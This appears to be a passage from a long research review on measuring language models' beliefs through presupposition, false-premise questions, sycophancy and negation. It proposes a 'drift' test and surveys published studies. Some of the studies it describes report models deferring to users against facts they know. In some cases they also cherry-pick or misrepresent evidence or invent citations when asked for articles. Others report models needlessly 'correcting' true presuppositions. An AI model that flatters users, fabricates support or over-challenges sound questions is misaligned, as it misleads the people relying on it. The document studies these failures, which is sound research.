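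A speaker's presuppositions are evidence of their beliefs only if the speaker is sincere. A novelist, for example, can presuppose anything. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models' answers reflect this, using sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Such a sentence may be true, but it is absurd to assert, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and most of the models' answers reflected this difference. When the speaker was described as reading aloud, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points if they reasoned before answering, and by 40 if they didn't.

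The models' choices as speakers did not match these judgements. Zheng and colleagues described a speaker whose evidence supports a claim but who believes the opposite, and asked the models what they could say in that position. The models would assert only what the speaker believed. But as listeners, they judged that "p, but I don't believe that" could come from a speaker in the same position. So a researcher can't learn how a model uses assertions by asking it to judge other people's. Because the positions were hypothetical, the experiment tests the models' rules for asserting things, not their own beliefs.

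### What should change and what should stay the same

Linguists use their test to check for one result, that an implication survives. A test of a model's beliefs needs two expected patterns, because some of the model's answers should change and others should stay the same.

"Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is the opposite of "Canberra is the capital of Australia", so a model that accepts one should reject the other. "Perhaps Canberra is the capital of Australia" makes a weaker claim, and the right answer to it depends on the logic of words like "perhaps". A researcher who expected the same answer to all three sentences would mistake sound reasoning for instability.

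By contrast, the "not" in "Tom didn't find out that Canberra is the capital" applies to Tom's finding out, not to the claim about Canberra. If a model reads this sentence and then has to say whether Canberra is the capital, its answer should be the same as it would have been without the sentence. So the model's answer about a claim should change according to the operator's meaning when the claim is directly under the operator, and stay the same when the sentence only presupposes the claim.

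A model can pass either part of the test alone without understanding the sentences. If it answers "yes" to everything, it passes the part where its answer should stay the same. If it reverses its answer at every "not", it correctly rejects "Canberra is not the capital", but it also wrongly changes its answer about Canberra after reading "Tom did not find out that Canberra is the capital". To pass both parts, a model has to be sensitive to what the "not" applies to.

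A belief test also differs from the linguist's test in what should survive. When a presupposition is false, the linguist still expects it to survive as part of the speaker's view. In a belief test, the model's own credence should survive, so the false presupposition should not affect it.

Jeretic, Warstadt and colleagues set a similar double requirement in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020), which introduced the IMPPRES dataset. They count a model's answer as evidence of projection only if the model passes the control with an ordinary entailment and also recognises the presupposition in the plain sentence.

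*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) applied two patterns to a model's own beliefs, but changed the model instead of the sentence. The researchers adjusted the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, to change its answer to one claim, and then checked its other answers. A model that is changed to accept that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain, but its answer on whether vipers are venomous should stay the same. The models were small, with about 100 million parameters, and scored below 70% for consistency across paraphrases.

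In conditionals, the expected result depends on where the claim appears. "If Tom found out that Canberra is the capital, he'll win the quiz" presupposes the claim in its "if" part, so the measured belief should stay the same. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead places a belief P after a condition x, in the form "Given x, P". It measures how strongly the model's representation of the whole sentence supports "true", as opposed to "false" or "neither". In the logic the paper adopts, the conditional has the same truth value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. A stable belief should then keep its support under any condition the model doesn't reject. This is reasonable if x is irrelevant to P. But if the model has no view on x, and x would count against P, support for "Given x, P" should fall even if the belief is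 stable.

Questions raise a different problem because some are not neutral requests for information. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" gives no hint of the answer, so it should yield the same credence as "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?" But "Are you sure?" challenges an answer already given. A model that then changes its answer could be responding reasonably, since the challenge may be a sign that the person knows better, or it could merely be deferring. "Isn't Sydney the capital?" suggests an answer, and, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous between agreement and disagreement. A belief test should therefore use affirmative questions that don't hint at the answer.

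### A test of one belief

The following test is an illustration constructed here, with invented numbers. The belief is that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Let b0 be the model's credence when the prompt contains only the neutral question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" A simple estimate is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The researcher then puts a carrier, a sentence with a presupposition about the capital, before the same question. Let b+ be the credence after a carrier that presupposes the claim, and b− the credence after one that presupposes a false rival, that Sydney is the capital. The carriers for b− could be:

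- Negation: "Tom didn't find out that Sydney is the capital."
- Polar question: "Did Tom find out that Sydney is the capital?"
- Epistemic modal: "Perhaps Tom found out that Sydney is the capital."
- Conditional antecedent: "If Tom found out that Sydney is the capital, he'll win the quiz."

Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" gives the carriers for b+. For each operator, the test of invariance is

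drift = b+ − b−

and the expected drift is 0. To test lawful change, the researcher asks separately whether it is true that Canberra is not the capital. The expected credence in this negated claim is 1 − b0.

The table gives results for the polar question. The third model answers "Yes" to everything.

| | Stable model | Unstable model | Model that always says "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
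| b+ | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| b− | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Drift | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Negated claim, expected | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Negated claim, measured | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

All three models seem to know the capital if we look only at the neutral question. The unstable model loses most of its confidence when the user assumes the capital is Sydney. It also gives the claim and its negation credences that add up to 1.45, when they should add up to 1. The model that always says "Yes" has no drift, and only its answer to the negated claim reveals the problem.

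Researchers should report b0 along with the drift, because a model with a credence of 0.5 in every condition would have no drift even though it had no belief either way. In the unstable model, the carrier about Canberra raised the credence by 0.06 and the one about Sydney lowered it by 0.55, so nearly all of the drift came from the false rival.

Some drift can be rational, because people usually presuppose things they believe, which makes a presupposition a kind of testimony. Suppose users are four times as likely to presuppose that a city is the capital if it is. Each carrier should then multiply or divide the model's odds by four. A model that starts at 0.5 should move to 0.8 or 0.2, a drift of 0.6, while a model that starts at 0.999 should hardly move, with a drift of 0.004. For the unstable model's fall from 0.90 to 0.35 to be rational, the user's passing assumption about Sydney would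 have to count as evidence of about 17 to 1. The expectation of zero drift therefore applies to facts that the model knows very well, so a city's location is a better choice for the test than last week's news.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, use a published score that resembles drift. They add matched nudges to a prompt, such as "I think maybe it's A" and "I think it's not A", and compare how often the model chooses A. Their score is

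S = log₁₀[(P(A | nudge towards A) + τ) / (P(A | nudge away from A) + τ)]

where τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the nudge made no difference. Because the score compares two conditions, it needs no correct answer, and Bhalla and Gligorić apply it to moral disputes and other contested questions.

For testing a factual belief, a difference works better than a ratio. If a carrier about Sydney lowers the credence in Canberra from 0.99 to 0.90 and raises the credence in Sydney from 0.01 to 0.10, the ratio gives a score of 0.04 for Canberra and 1 for Sydney. Drift, which is a difference, is 0.09 for both. The nudges in *SWAY* also state the user's opinion openly. The paper calls them presuppositions, but they aren't presuppositions in the linguists' sense, so the results don't show how models respond to those.

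One weakness of the Canberra test is that its final question draws attention to the fact being tested. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, presented 25 falsehoods in five ways to Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, it did so for between one and four. These prompts differed in both how they expressed the falsehood and what they asked about, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that a direct question could make a belief look more stable than it is in ordinary conversation. A researcher should therefore also let the model respond freely to the carrier and check whether it corrects the user.

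### Controls and the errors they prevent

A low credence after "Did Tom find out that Sydney is the capital?" might have nothing to do with presupposition, because the words "Sydney is the capital" could have the same effect wherever they appear. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models and found that putting a sentence in the prompt made the models more likely to produce it as an answer, even when it was false, as with "Tokyo is part of France." The effect was smaller in larger models. Switching off 2% to 4% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, also reduced it without hurting performance.

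The researcher can use the linguists' control here too, running the same test with carriers such as "Does Tom think that Sydney is the capital?" If the drift is 0.61 with "find out" and 0.58 with "think", mere mention of the clause explains most of it. The control isn't perfect, because *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that "think" hints at falsehood. That hint could reduce the drift with "think" and make the effect of presupposition look larger than it is. A carrier that asks how many words there are in "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would mention the clause without that hint.

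Including false rivals to true claims also keeps a test from mistaking agreement for knowledge. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on roughly 13,000 claims, mostly true or false, with five versions of each query, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. The models agreed more as the wording became more insistent, whether the claim was true or false. If the test had used only true claims, this rise in agreement would have looked like an improvement in accuracy. However, the strongest versions both presuppose the claim and tell the model to argue for it, so some of the agreement may come from following that instruction.

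A test should also have as many questions with the correct answer "no" as "yes". Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models about the positions of German political parties, using pairs of the form "Is it true that F?" and "Is it true that not-F?" GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the questions correctly when the answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". For Mistral 7B the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, observed that some models favoured "no" instead, so they asked about both the true answer and its false rival. In the Canberra test, this means also asking "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" after every carrier. A general preference for "yes" would raise the credence in both cities, whereas real drift towards Sydney would raise the credence in Sydney and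 lower it in Canberra.

Unfamiliar facts are useful for comparison. If a model drifts as much on the capital of Australia as on the capital of an obscure province, knowing the fact isn't keeping its answers stable. The researcher also has to check which facts the model knew to begin with, because a single acceptance rate would mix up ignorance with a failure to use knowledge. A model that always took Sydney to be the capital hasn't drifted when it accepts a question that presupposes this. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked two direct questions about each fact, three times each, and sorted the facts by how many of the six answers were correct. They then asked questions that presupposed the opposite of each fact, such as whether voters had found out that a party held a position it in fact opposes. When GPT-4o had got at most one direct answer right, it accepted the falsehood in all three attempts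 for 85% of these questions. When it had got all six right, it rejected the falsehood in all three attempts for 53%.

Finally, a test needs several triggers, because a model may have learned a habit tied to a particular word. In Sieker and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o accepted 14% of false presuppositions that came from factive verbs but only 4% of those from quantifiers. For Llama 3 the rates were 50% and 49%, so the results for one model don't predict which triggers will affect another. The Canberra test could add "Was Tom surprised that Sydney is the capital?" and "Has Tom moved house since Sydney became the capital?" People's readings also vary by verb and operator, as Hofmann and colleagues showed, but the expected drift for a well-known fact stays near zero in every case, because no reading of a sentence about Tom should change a well-informed addressee's belief about Australia's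 capital.

### The nearest published studies

No published study appears to have tested a model's own beliefs with all four operators. Datasets such as PROPRES, by Asami and Sugawara, cover all four, but they test how a model judges what follows from a given sentence, not what the model itself believes.

The 2025 experiment by Sieker and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They combined 23 triggers with three kinds of embedding (a question, a negation and a modal), two levels of plausibility and eight pairings of German parties, which gave 1,104 prompts. Every prompt falsely presupposed that a politician had taken part in another party's conference. They ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and annotators labelled each reply as accepting the falsehood, rejecting it or being imprecise.

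The embedding made no significant difference to GPT-4o, which rejected between 83% and 85% of the falsehoods in all three conditions. Llama 3 rejected 21% with a question, 16% with a negation and 9% with a modal ("possibly"). It rejected fewer with a modal because it gave more imprecise replies, which rose from 27% with a question to 45% with a modal. Its acceptance rate also fell slightly, from 53% to 46%. Mistral accepted more than 90% of the falsehoods overall, so Sieker and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

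These results fall well short of a full family test. All the prompts, including those with a negation or a modal, were yes/no questions. For example, one asked whether the audience did "not applaud after Lars Klingbeil gave a speech" at a rival party's conference. So the experiment compares a question with a question plus "not" or "possibly", and it can't isolate the effect of either word. It also included no conditional, no neutral question to check what the models believed beforehand, and no carrier with a true presupposition.

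GPT-4o's answers also varied with the kind of event. It rejected 94% of the presuppositions about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but 74% of those about ordinary ones, such as speeches. It may have judged how plausible each event was, without having a prior belief about whether it took place. A fact such as the capital of Australia would make a better test item, because a model can have a definite view of it before reading the carrier.

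The study by Du and colleagues is better in this respect. They took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, including presuppositions, "might", belief reports, questions and conditionals. For each of 16 models, they kept only the facts that the model answered correctly in both directions without the false alternative in the prompt. They then added it and, among the cases in which the model consistently gave either the true or the false answer, measured the share in which it gave the false one. Models switched less often than average after weak claims with words like "might", reports of other people's beliefs, questions and counterfactuals, and more often after commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France".

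Most of these expressions don't test projection, though. In "The capital of France might be London", "might" applies to the false claim itself, so the user is offering the claim as a possibility, not taking it for granted. In "If Berlin is the capital of Germany, then London is the capital of France", the false claim is in the main clause, so anyone who accepts the "if" part is asked to accept that claim too. The study also has no negation condition. Since every added claim is false, its data provide something like b0 and b−, but nothing like b+.

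## Do models keep to what they know when a question assumes the opposite?

A question with a false presupposition can't be answered directly without going along with something untrue. Lachenmaier and colleagues introduce such questions with the example of Peter, who wrongly believes that France has a king and asks Mary, who knows it doesn't, "How old is the king of France?" Mary could correct Peter by saying that France has no king. She could avoid the question, perhaps by remarking that royal ages are hard to keep track of. Or she could accept the presupposition and say "65", which would leave Peter thinking that she also believes France has a king.

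Models' replies fall into the same three groups. Replies that sidestep the question can be hard to spot because they look cautious. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user who has read that vaccines cause autism asks for the mechanism. One reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". It avoids endorsing the link but doesn't tell the user that scientists firmly reject it.

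Experiments with such questions are the closest existing thing to a projection test of a model's own beliefs. The presupposition still holds when the sentence is a question, so the model is answering someone who takes a falsehood for granted, and the researcher can see whether the model keeps its own view. As in the Canberra test, the researcher must first establish that the model knows the fact. If Mary had no idea whether France had a king, her answer of "65" would show only that she didn't know.

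### How often models let false presuppositions pass

The largest recent study, by Sathyanathan and colleagues, used claims about health, science and general knowledge, each with five queries of increasing strength. An invented claim, that vitamin C cures colds, shows how the scale works:

- Neutral: "Does vitamin C cure colds?"
- Mild: "I think vitamin C might cure colds. Is that right?"
- Unequivocal: "Which studies show that vitamin C cures colds?"
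- Writing request: "Write an article on how vitamin C cures colds."
- Writing demand: the same request, insisting on citations.

Another language model labelled each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators. The table shows how often models disagreed with false claims and agreed with true ones, averaged over the five versions. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before it replied, and these results are compared with those of the same model with reasoning off or at its minimum.

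| Model | False claims, no reasoning (%) | False claims, reasoning (%) | True claims, no reasoning (%) | True claims, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45 | 58 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55 | 67 | 77 | 70 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60 | 66 | 80 | 77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63 | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 73 | 70 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 74 | 87 | 86 |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. Some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to disagree. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B challenged more false claims but also accepted fewer true ones.

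The range of 26% to 42% is a rough measure of how models handle presuppositions, because it includes the neutral question, which presupposes nothing, and counts neutral replies as failures. The mild version states an opinion openly, and the last two also tell the model what to write, so only the unequivocal version tests presupposition by itself. The study didn't check whether a model knew each fact. A researcher could partly check this with the study's data by taking only the false claims that a model rejected in the neutral version and counting how many it still rejected in the unequivocal one.

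Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In most of these, the model made small factual errors and built on them until it reached a confident wrong conclusion. This looks more like weak knowledge than firm knowledge being overruled. But in 43% of cases, the model selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

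Newer models also accept false presuppositions when they can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked each of several chatbots 100 news questions with false premises. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting the false premises, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. The chatbots tended to assume the user's version of events was true and look for reports that fitted it. Because they had to look up the news, these failures are better evidence of how they search than of whether they keep an existing belief.

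### Direct and loaded questions

Lachenmaier and colleagues checked what the models knew by asking them directly about German parties' positions, taken from an official voting-advice tool. They also asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of those positions. For example, they asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD was not in favour of permanent border controls between EU countries, when the AfD is in favour of them. Llama 3 accepted the falsehood, replying that voters' opinions were hard to judge but that many seemed to be angry about the AfD's stance.

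The table compares the replies with those in the conference study by Sieker and colleagues, which used the same models and categories.

| Model | Party positions: accepted / imprecise / rejected (%) | Conference events: accepted / imprecise / rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 / 21 / 38 | 10 / 6 / 84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 / 48 / 21 | 50 / 34 / 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 / 26 / 10 | 92 / 6 / 2 |

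GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many falsehoods about conferences as about party positions, but it probably didn't know more about the conferences. A politician is unlikely to appear at a rival's conference, whereas a party could plausibly be for or against most policies. A high rejection rate may therefore mean only that the model could easily guess that the claims were false.

GPT-4o did best on the positions it knew well, judging by its answers to the direct questions. When two or three of its six direct answers were right, it accepted the falsehood in all three attempts for 41% of the loaded questions. With four or five right, it did so for 31%. Mistral was less consistent. Even when all six of its direct answers were right, its most common result was to accept the falsehood every time (33% of the loaded questions). Knowledge seemed to help Llama somewhat, but Llama answered only 51%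 of the direct questions correctly, so some of the facts it appeared to know may have been lucky guesses.

GPT-4o was also more likely to reject falsehoods about the AfD than about other parties, even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the AfD's position. In the conference study, it rejected about 91% of falsehoods that paired the AfD with the left-wing Die Linke, but only 70% of those that paired Die Linke with the centre-left SPD. This could reflect political bias, a general tendency to reject claims about controversial parties, or a sensible estimate that politically distant parties are less likely to share a platform. Under any of these explanations, the model can reject a falsehood without knowing the relevant fact.

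Llama's acceptance rate ranged from 44% to 67% depending on trigger type. Sieker and colleagues found that trigger type had few effects on its own, but many that depended on the embedding or on how likely the event was.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) makes a similar comparison between direct and loaded questions, using invented names and terms. It combines parts of real ones into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and leaves out any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Six widely used open models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant, which presupposes that they exist.

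This is consistent with models describing things whose existence they would deny if asked directly, but the averages don't show how often a model denied and then described the same thing. Describing an invented term also isn't always a mistake. For example, one of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably explain that the phrase would mean a skin inflammation caused by it. The models that most often declined to describe invented things also tended to decline more often when the thing was real.

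### Recognising a correction and making one

A model may fail to correct a false presupposition even though it can recognise a correction. To test this, Sieker and Zarrieß gave the three models from the German studies a question, its false presupposition and a reply, and asked whether the reply accepted the presupposition, rejected it or was unclear. They counted a judgement as correct if it matched the human annotators' label. On the conference questions, Mistral judged over 30% of replies correctly, but it had rejected only 2% of the false presuppositions when answering the questions itself. GPT-4o was about as good at judging replies as at rejecting false presuppositions on the conference questions, and better at judging on the questions about party positions.

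Sieker and Zarrieß also compared the two abilities question by question. GPT-4o had replied correctly to 97% of the conference questions it judged correctly, and to 3% of those it misjudged. They take this as a sign that judging and replying are linked in GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was judging its own replies, there may be a simpler explanation. A judge that called nearly every reply a rejection would be right whenever GPT-4o had rejected the falsehood and wrong whenever it hadn't, which would produce almost the same figures.

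For Llama the relationship was reversed. Its own replies were right for 6% of the conference questions it judged correctly and 22% of those it misjudged. Again, this could be because it tends to call most replies acceptances.

The gap between recognising and producing a correction also appears with stronger models and a different kind of mistake. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 requests for help that start from the wrong method, such as asking how to drive in a screw with a hammer. A language model wrote 6,272 of them from how-to articles, and most of the rest were real questions from online forums. Given a choice of replies, models picked the one that addressed the person's real goal up to 84% of the time. When they wrote their own replies to real questions from technical forums, no model identified the misconception in more than 63% of cases, compared with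 79% to 90% for human answers.

The human figure probably overstates human performance, because the researchers selected forum threads in which somebody had pointed out this kind of mistake. The multiple-choice format also helps models by showing them the better reply, much as the judging prompt in the German study stated the false presupposition.

### Missing knowledge and failure to notice

A model may accept a false presupposition for at least four reasons, each of which requires a different control. It may not know the fact, it may not notice the presupposition, it may accommodate the presupposition to be cooperative, or it may defer to the user.

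A researcher can rule out missing knowledge as the cause of a failure by keeping only the facts that the model gets right beforehand. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this for tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, by requiring a "yes" to the true statement and a "no" to the false one. The results of Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge explains many of GPT-4o's failures, but not all. For 47% of the questions about facts the model seemed to know well, at least one of its three replies failed to reject the falsehood.

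It is hard to isolate a model's failure to notice a false assumption, because telling it to look for one can also make it more suspicious of every question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this with real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which contained false assumptions. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false assumptions. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. With the same instruction, Qwen 2.5 7B challenged 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart.

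Wagner found some evidence that the models had information they weren't using. Each method was scored on how well it separated questions with false presuppositions from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five models scored between 0.43 and 0.67 when asked whether a question's premise was sound. Simple classifiers trained on their activations scored between 0.69 and 0.73, while one that used only the words in the questions scored 0.59. Wagner then used a classifier trained on activations to decide when Llama should check for a false assumption. With this guidance, Llama challenged 42% of the false presuppositions and only 14% of the sound questions.

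So part of the problem is that models don't use a weak signal in their own activations. But Wagner didn't check whether the models knew the facts behind each question, and a score near 0.7 is low enough that they may not have known many of them.

Another way to spare the model from having to notice a presupposition is to state it and ask whether it's true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, did this with presuppositions about entities in Wikidata, an online database. Without extra documents to consult, Llama 3 8B rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but also 77% of the true ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did much better, rejecting 92% of the false ones and 26% of the true ones. But with presuppositions about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones and 67% of the true ones. So noticing a presupposition about an obscure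 or specialised fact isn't enough, because models are also bad at checking whether it's true.

Wang and colleagues compared methods for catching false presuppositions, including special prompts, additional training and systems that extract each presupposition and check it. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on questions without them, because they "corrected" things that were true.

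To estimate how much this matters in practice, the researchers looked at 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13% had a false presupposition. They scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the average score for questions with false presuppositions (F) and for sound questions (T) accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

On this measure, a method that gains one point on questions with false presuppositions is worthwhile only if it loses less than about 0.15 of a point on sound ones. None of the special methods beat simply asking the model to answer the question. The exact trade-off is uncertain because 100 questions is a small sample, and the formula treats every mistake as equally serious, even though accepting a false assumption about cancer treatment could do far more harm than an unnecessary correction. Still, the result shows that a high rejection rate is poor evidence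 of knowledge unless the model also accepts true presuppositions. The German studies analysed only false presuppositions, although Lachenmaier and colleagues had collected replies to true ones.

The cleanest test of whether a model fails because it doesn't notice a false assumption would use facts the model demonstrably knows. A researcher could ask the model to list what each question assumes before answering it, and include matched questions whose assumptions are true. If the model then corrected only the false assumptions, its earlier failures would have come from not noticing them. None of these studies combined all three steps.

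### Accommodation and deference

People often accept a presupposition because they trust the speaker to know. Sieker and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I have to take my dog to the vet." A listener who had never heard of the dog would normally accept that it exists, but might be doubtful if the speaker had mentioned a pet penguin. If models do the same, they should accept plausible presuppositions more readily than implausible ones. They did in the conference study, where GPT-4o accepted 18% of falsehoods about ordinary activities but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, and Llama accepted 58% and 43%.

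This result supports accommodation as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out missing knowledge, because the models may have guessed how likely each event was. Accommodation is reasonable only if the listener doesn't know that the presupposition is false, or thinks the falsehood doesn't matter to the conversation, so it wouldn't justify telling Peter the age of the king of France.

A better control would compare assumptions about the user's own life, which the user would know about, with assumptions about public facts that the model knows. A cooperative listener should accept the assumption about the dog and correct the one about the king. A researcher could also vary whether the falsehood matters, for instance by having the user mention a decision that depends on it. None of these studies has tried either.

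Deference differs from accommodation in that the model gives way to the user even when it has good reason not to. One sign of deference would be that models change their answers depending on how sure the user sounds, even without new evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić tested this by adding nudges to moral disputes, comparisons between two answers, and debate questions, and varying whether the nudges expressed low, medium or high certainty. In most cases, the models gave way more when the user sounded more certain, and nudges phrased as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect.

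The ratios here are converted from their logarithmic scores. On moral disputes from Reddit, when the user expressed low certainty, Mistral Large 3 was about 1.9 times as likely to find the poster at fault after a command nudging it towards that verdict as after one nudging it away. When the user expressed high certainty, it was 4.4 times as likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much steadier, with an average ratio of about 1.3. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly against the user, especially when the user sounded certain.

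Some of the largest scores are less informative than they look. Mistral's highest was 5.97, for a choice between two answers labelled A and B. Given the tiny constant in the formula, Mistral must have chosen A about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. That is a strong effect, but if Mistral had chosen A just once in the 500 cases where it was nudged away, the score would have been about 2.7.

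Telling the models not to be sycophantic had mixed results and made some of them worse. Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by giving the models ten worked examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's score on debate questions with high-certainty nudges from 1.40 to 0.02. But it also pushed Haiku further against the user, so it didn't simply restore each model's independent opinion.

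These experiments isolate deference well, but not for known facts. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes a design that would work for these. Models answer the same factual question with and without a user's mistaken belief, and the paper counts how often their answers change from correct to incorrect. It counts changes from correct to "uncertain" separately, because a model that makes this change has given up the correct answer without agreeing with the user. This distinction would be just as useful for questions with false presuppositions, which many models answer evasively.

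Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the human habit of saving face by avoiding corrections that would embarrass the other person. Their evidence is that GPT-4o and Mistral answered direct questions more accurately when the correct answer was "yes". But a direct question such as "Is it true that the AfD is in favour of border controls?" doesn't reveal what the user thinks, so answering "no" wouldn't correct the user. A general preference for "yes" would explain the result equally well.

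A researcher could isolate deference to a presupposition by keeping the known fact and the trigger fixed and changing only whose question it is. The user could either ask the loaded question directly or ask how to reply to a stranger who had posted it online. A model that defers to users should correct the stranger more often. The evidence for deference is strong for openly stated opinions, but it is weaker for presupposed claims that a model knows to be false, because no study described so far has made this comparison.

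### Accepting a falsehood without believing it

A person can answer a question as asked without believing what it presupposes. Mary might say "65" because she thinks Peter is joking, or because she isn't paying attention. GPT-4o sometimes answered every direct question about a party's position correctly but still accepted the opposite when a loaded question assumed it. A researcher who used only the loaded question would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o believed the falsehood, while the direct questions alone would not have shown how easily it went along with one.

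When Minerva-7B gave a wrong answer, Davide and Collovà looked for the correct one inside the model. They used a tool that converts activations into a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce. In 25 of 29 errors, the correct word was among the top ten at some point in the later-middle layers, although it didn't appear in the reply. Eighteen of these 25 came from questions that presupposed the falsehood.

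Davide and Collovà then removed the part of the activations that corresponded to the false word and had the model answer again. It gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases and a worse answer than before in three. Removing a random component of the same size corrected none. They conclude that the model has the correct information internally but suppresses it.

The experiment shows that the false word in the prompt was blocking a correct answer in some cases, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden belief. In a question about the *Mona Lisa*, "Leonardo" would rank highly simply because the name so often occurs with the painting. It could therefore be the model's second choice, and become the answer once the false name is gone, even if the model has no belief about who painted it.

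A simpler test would be to ask a question with a false presupposition and, if the model accepts it, ask about the presupposition directly in the same conversation. For example, a model might give an age for the king of France. If it then denied that France has a king, it would have accepted the presupposition without believing it. If it said that France does have a king, despite denying this in a separate conversation, the first question would have changed its answer about the fact itself.

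## Do a model's answers change as they should under negation?

As in the Canberra test, a model that accepts a claim should reject its negation, and its credences in the two should add up to 1. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the rule for tasks with three possible verdicts: negating a claim swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "unknown" unchanged.

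Negating a question that begins with "what" or "who" rules out the answer to the original question but allows almost any other. "Madrid" is a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but answering "Paris" shows only that the model no longer answers "Madrid".

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that a language model's probabilities for a claim and its negation cannot add up to 1. A model spreads its probability over all the strings it might write next, so a sentence and its negation together receive less than 1 if any other string has some chance of appearing. The proof is sound for the probability of writing a sentence, but it doesn't apply to the Canberra test, in which the researcher asks two separate questions and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each. The two resulting credences can add up to 1, but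 only experiments can show whether they do.

Older models often ignored "not". In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, often failed to distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones. In 2023, Thinh Truong and colleagues found similar problems in GPT-3 and related models. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from earlier work in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that models could do better when an affirmative paraphrase replaced the negated text, an early hint that the difficulty lay in the wording.

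### Repeated answers in current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six benchmarks: two about facts that a model has to recall, two about documents describing fictional worlds, and two about pictures. They negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They then used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to screen the results for grammar, clarity and whether the negation applied to the whole question, which left 105,048 of 126,756 pairs. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can change the meaning to "at no time".

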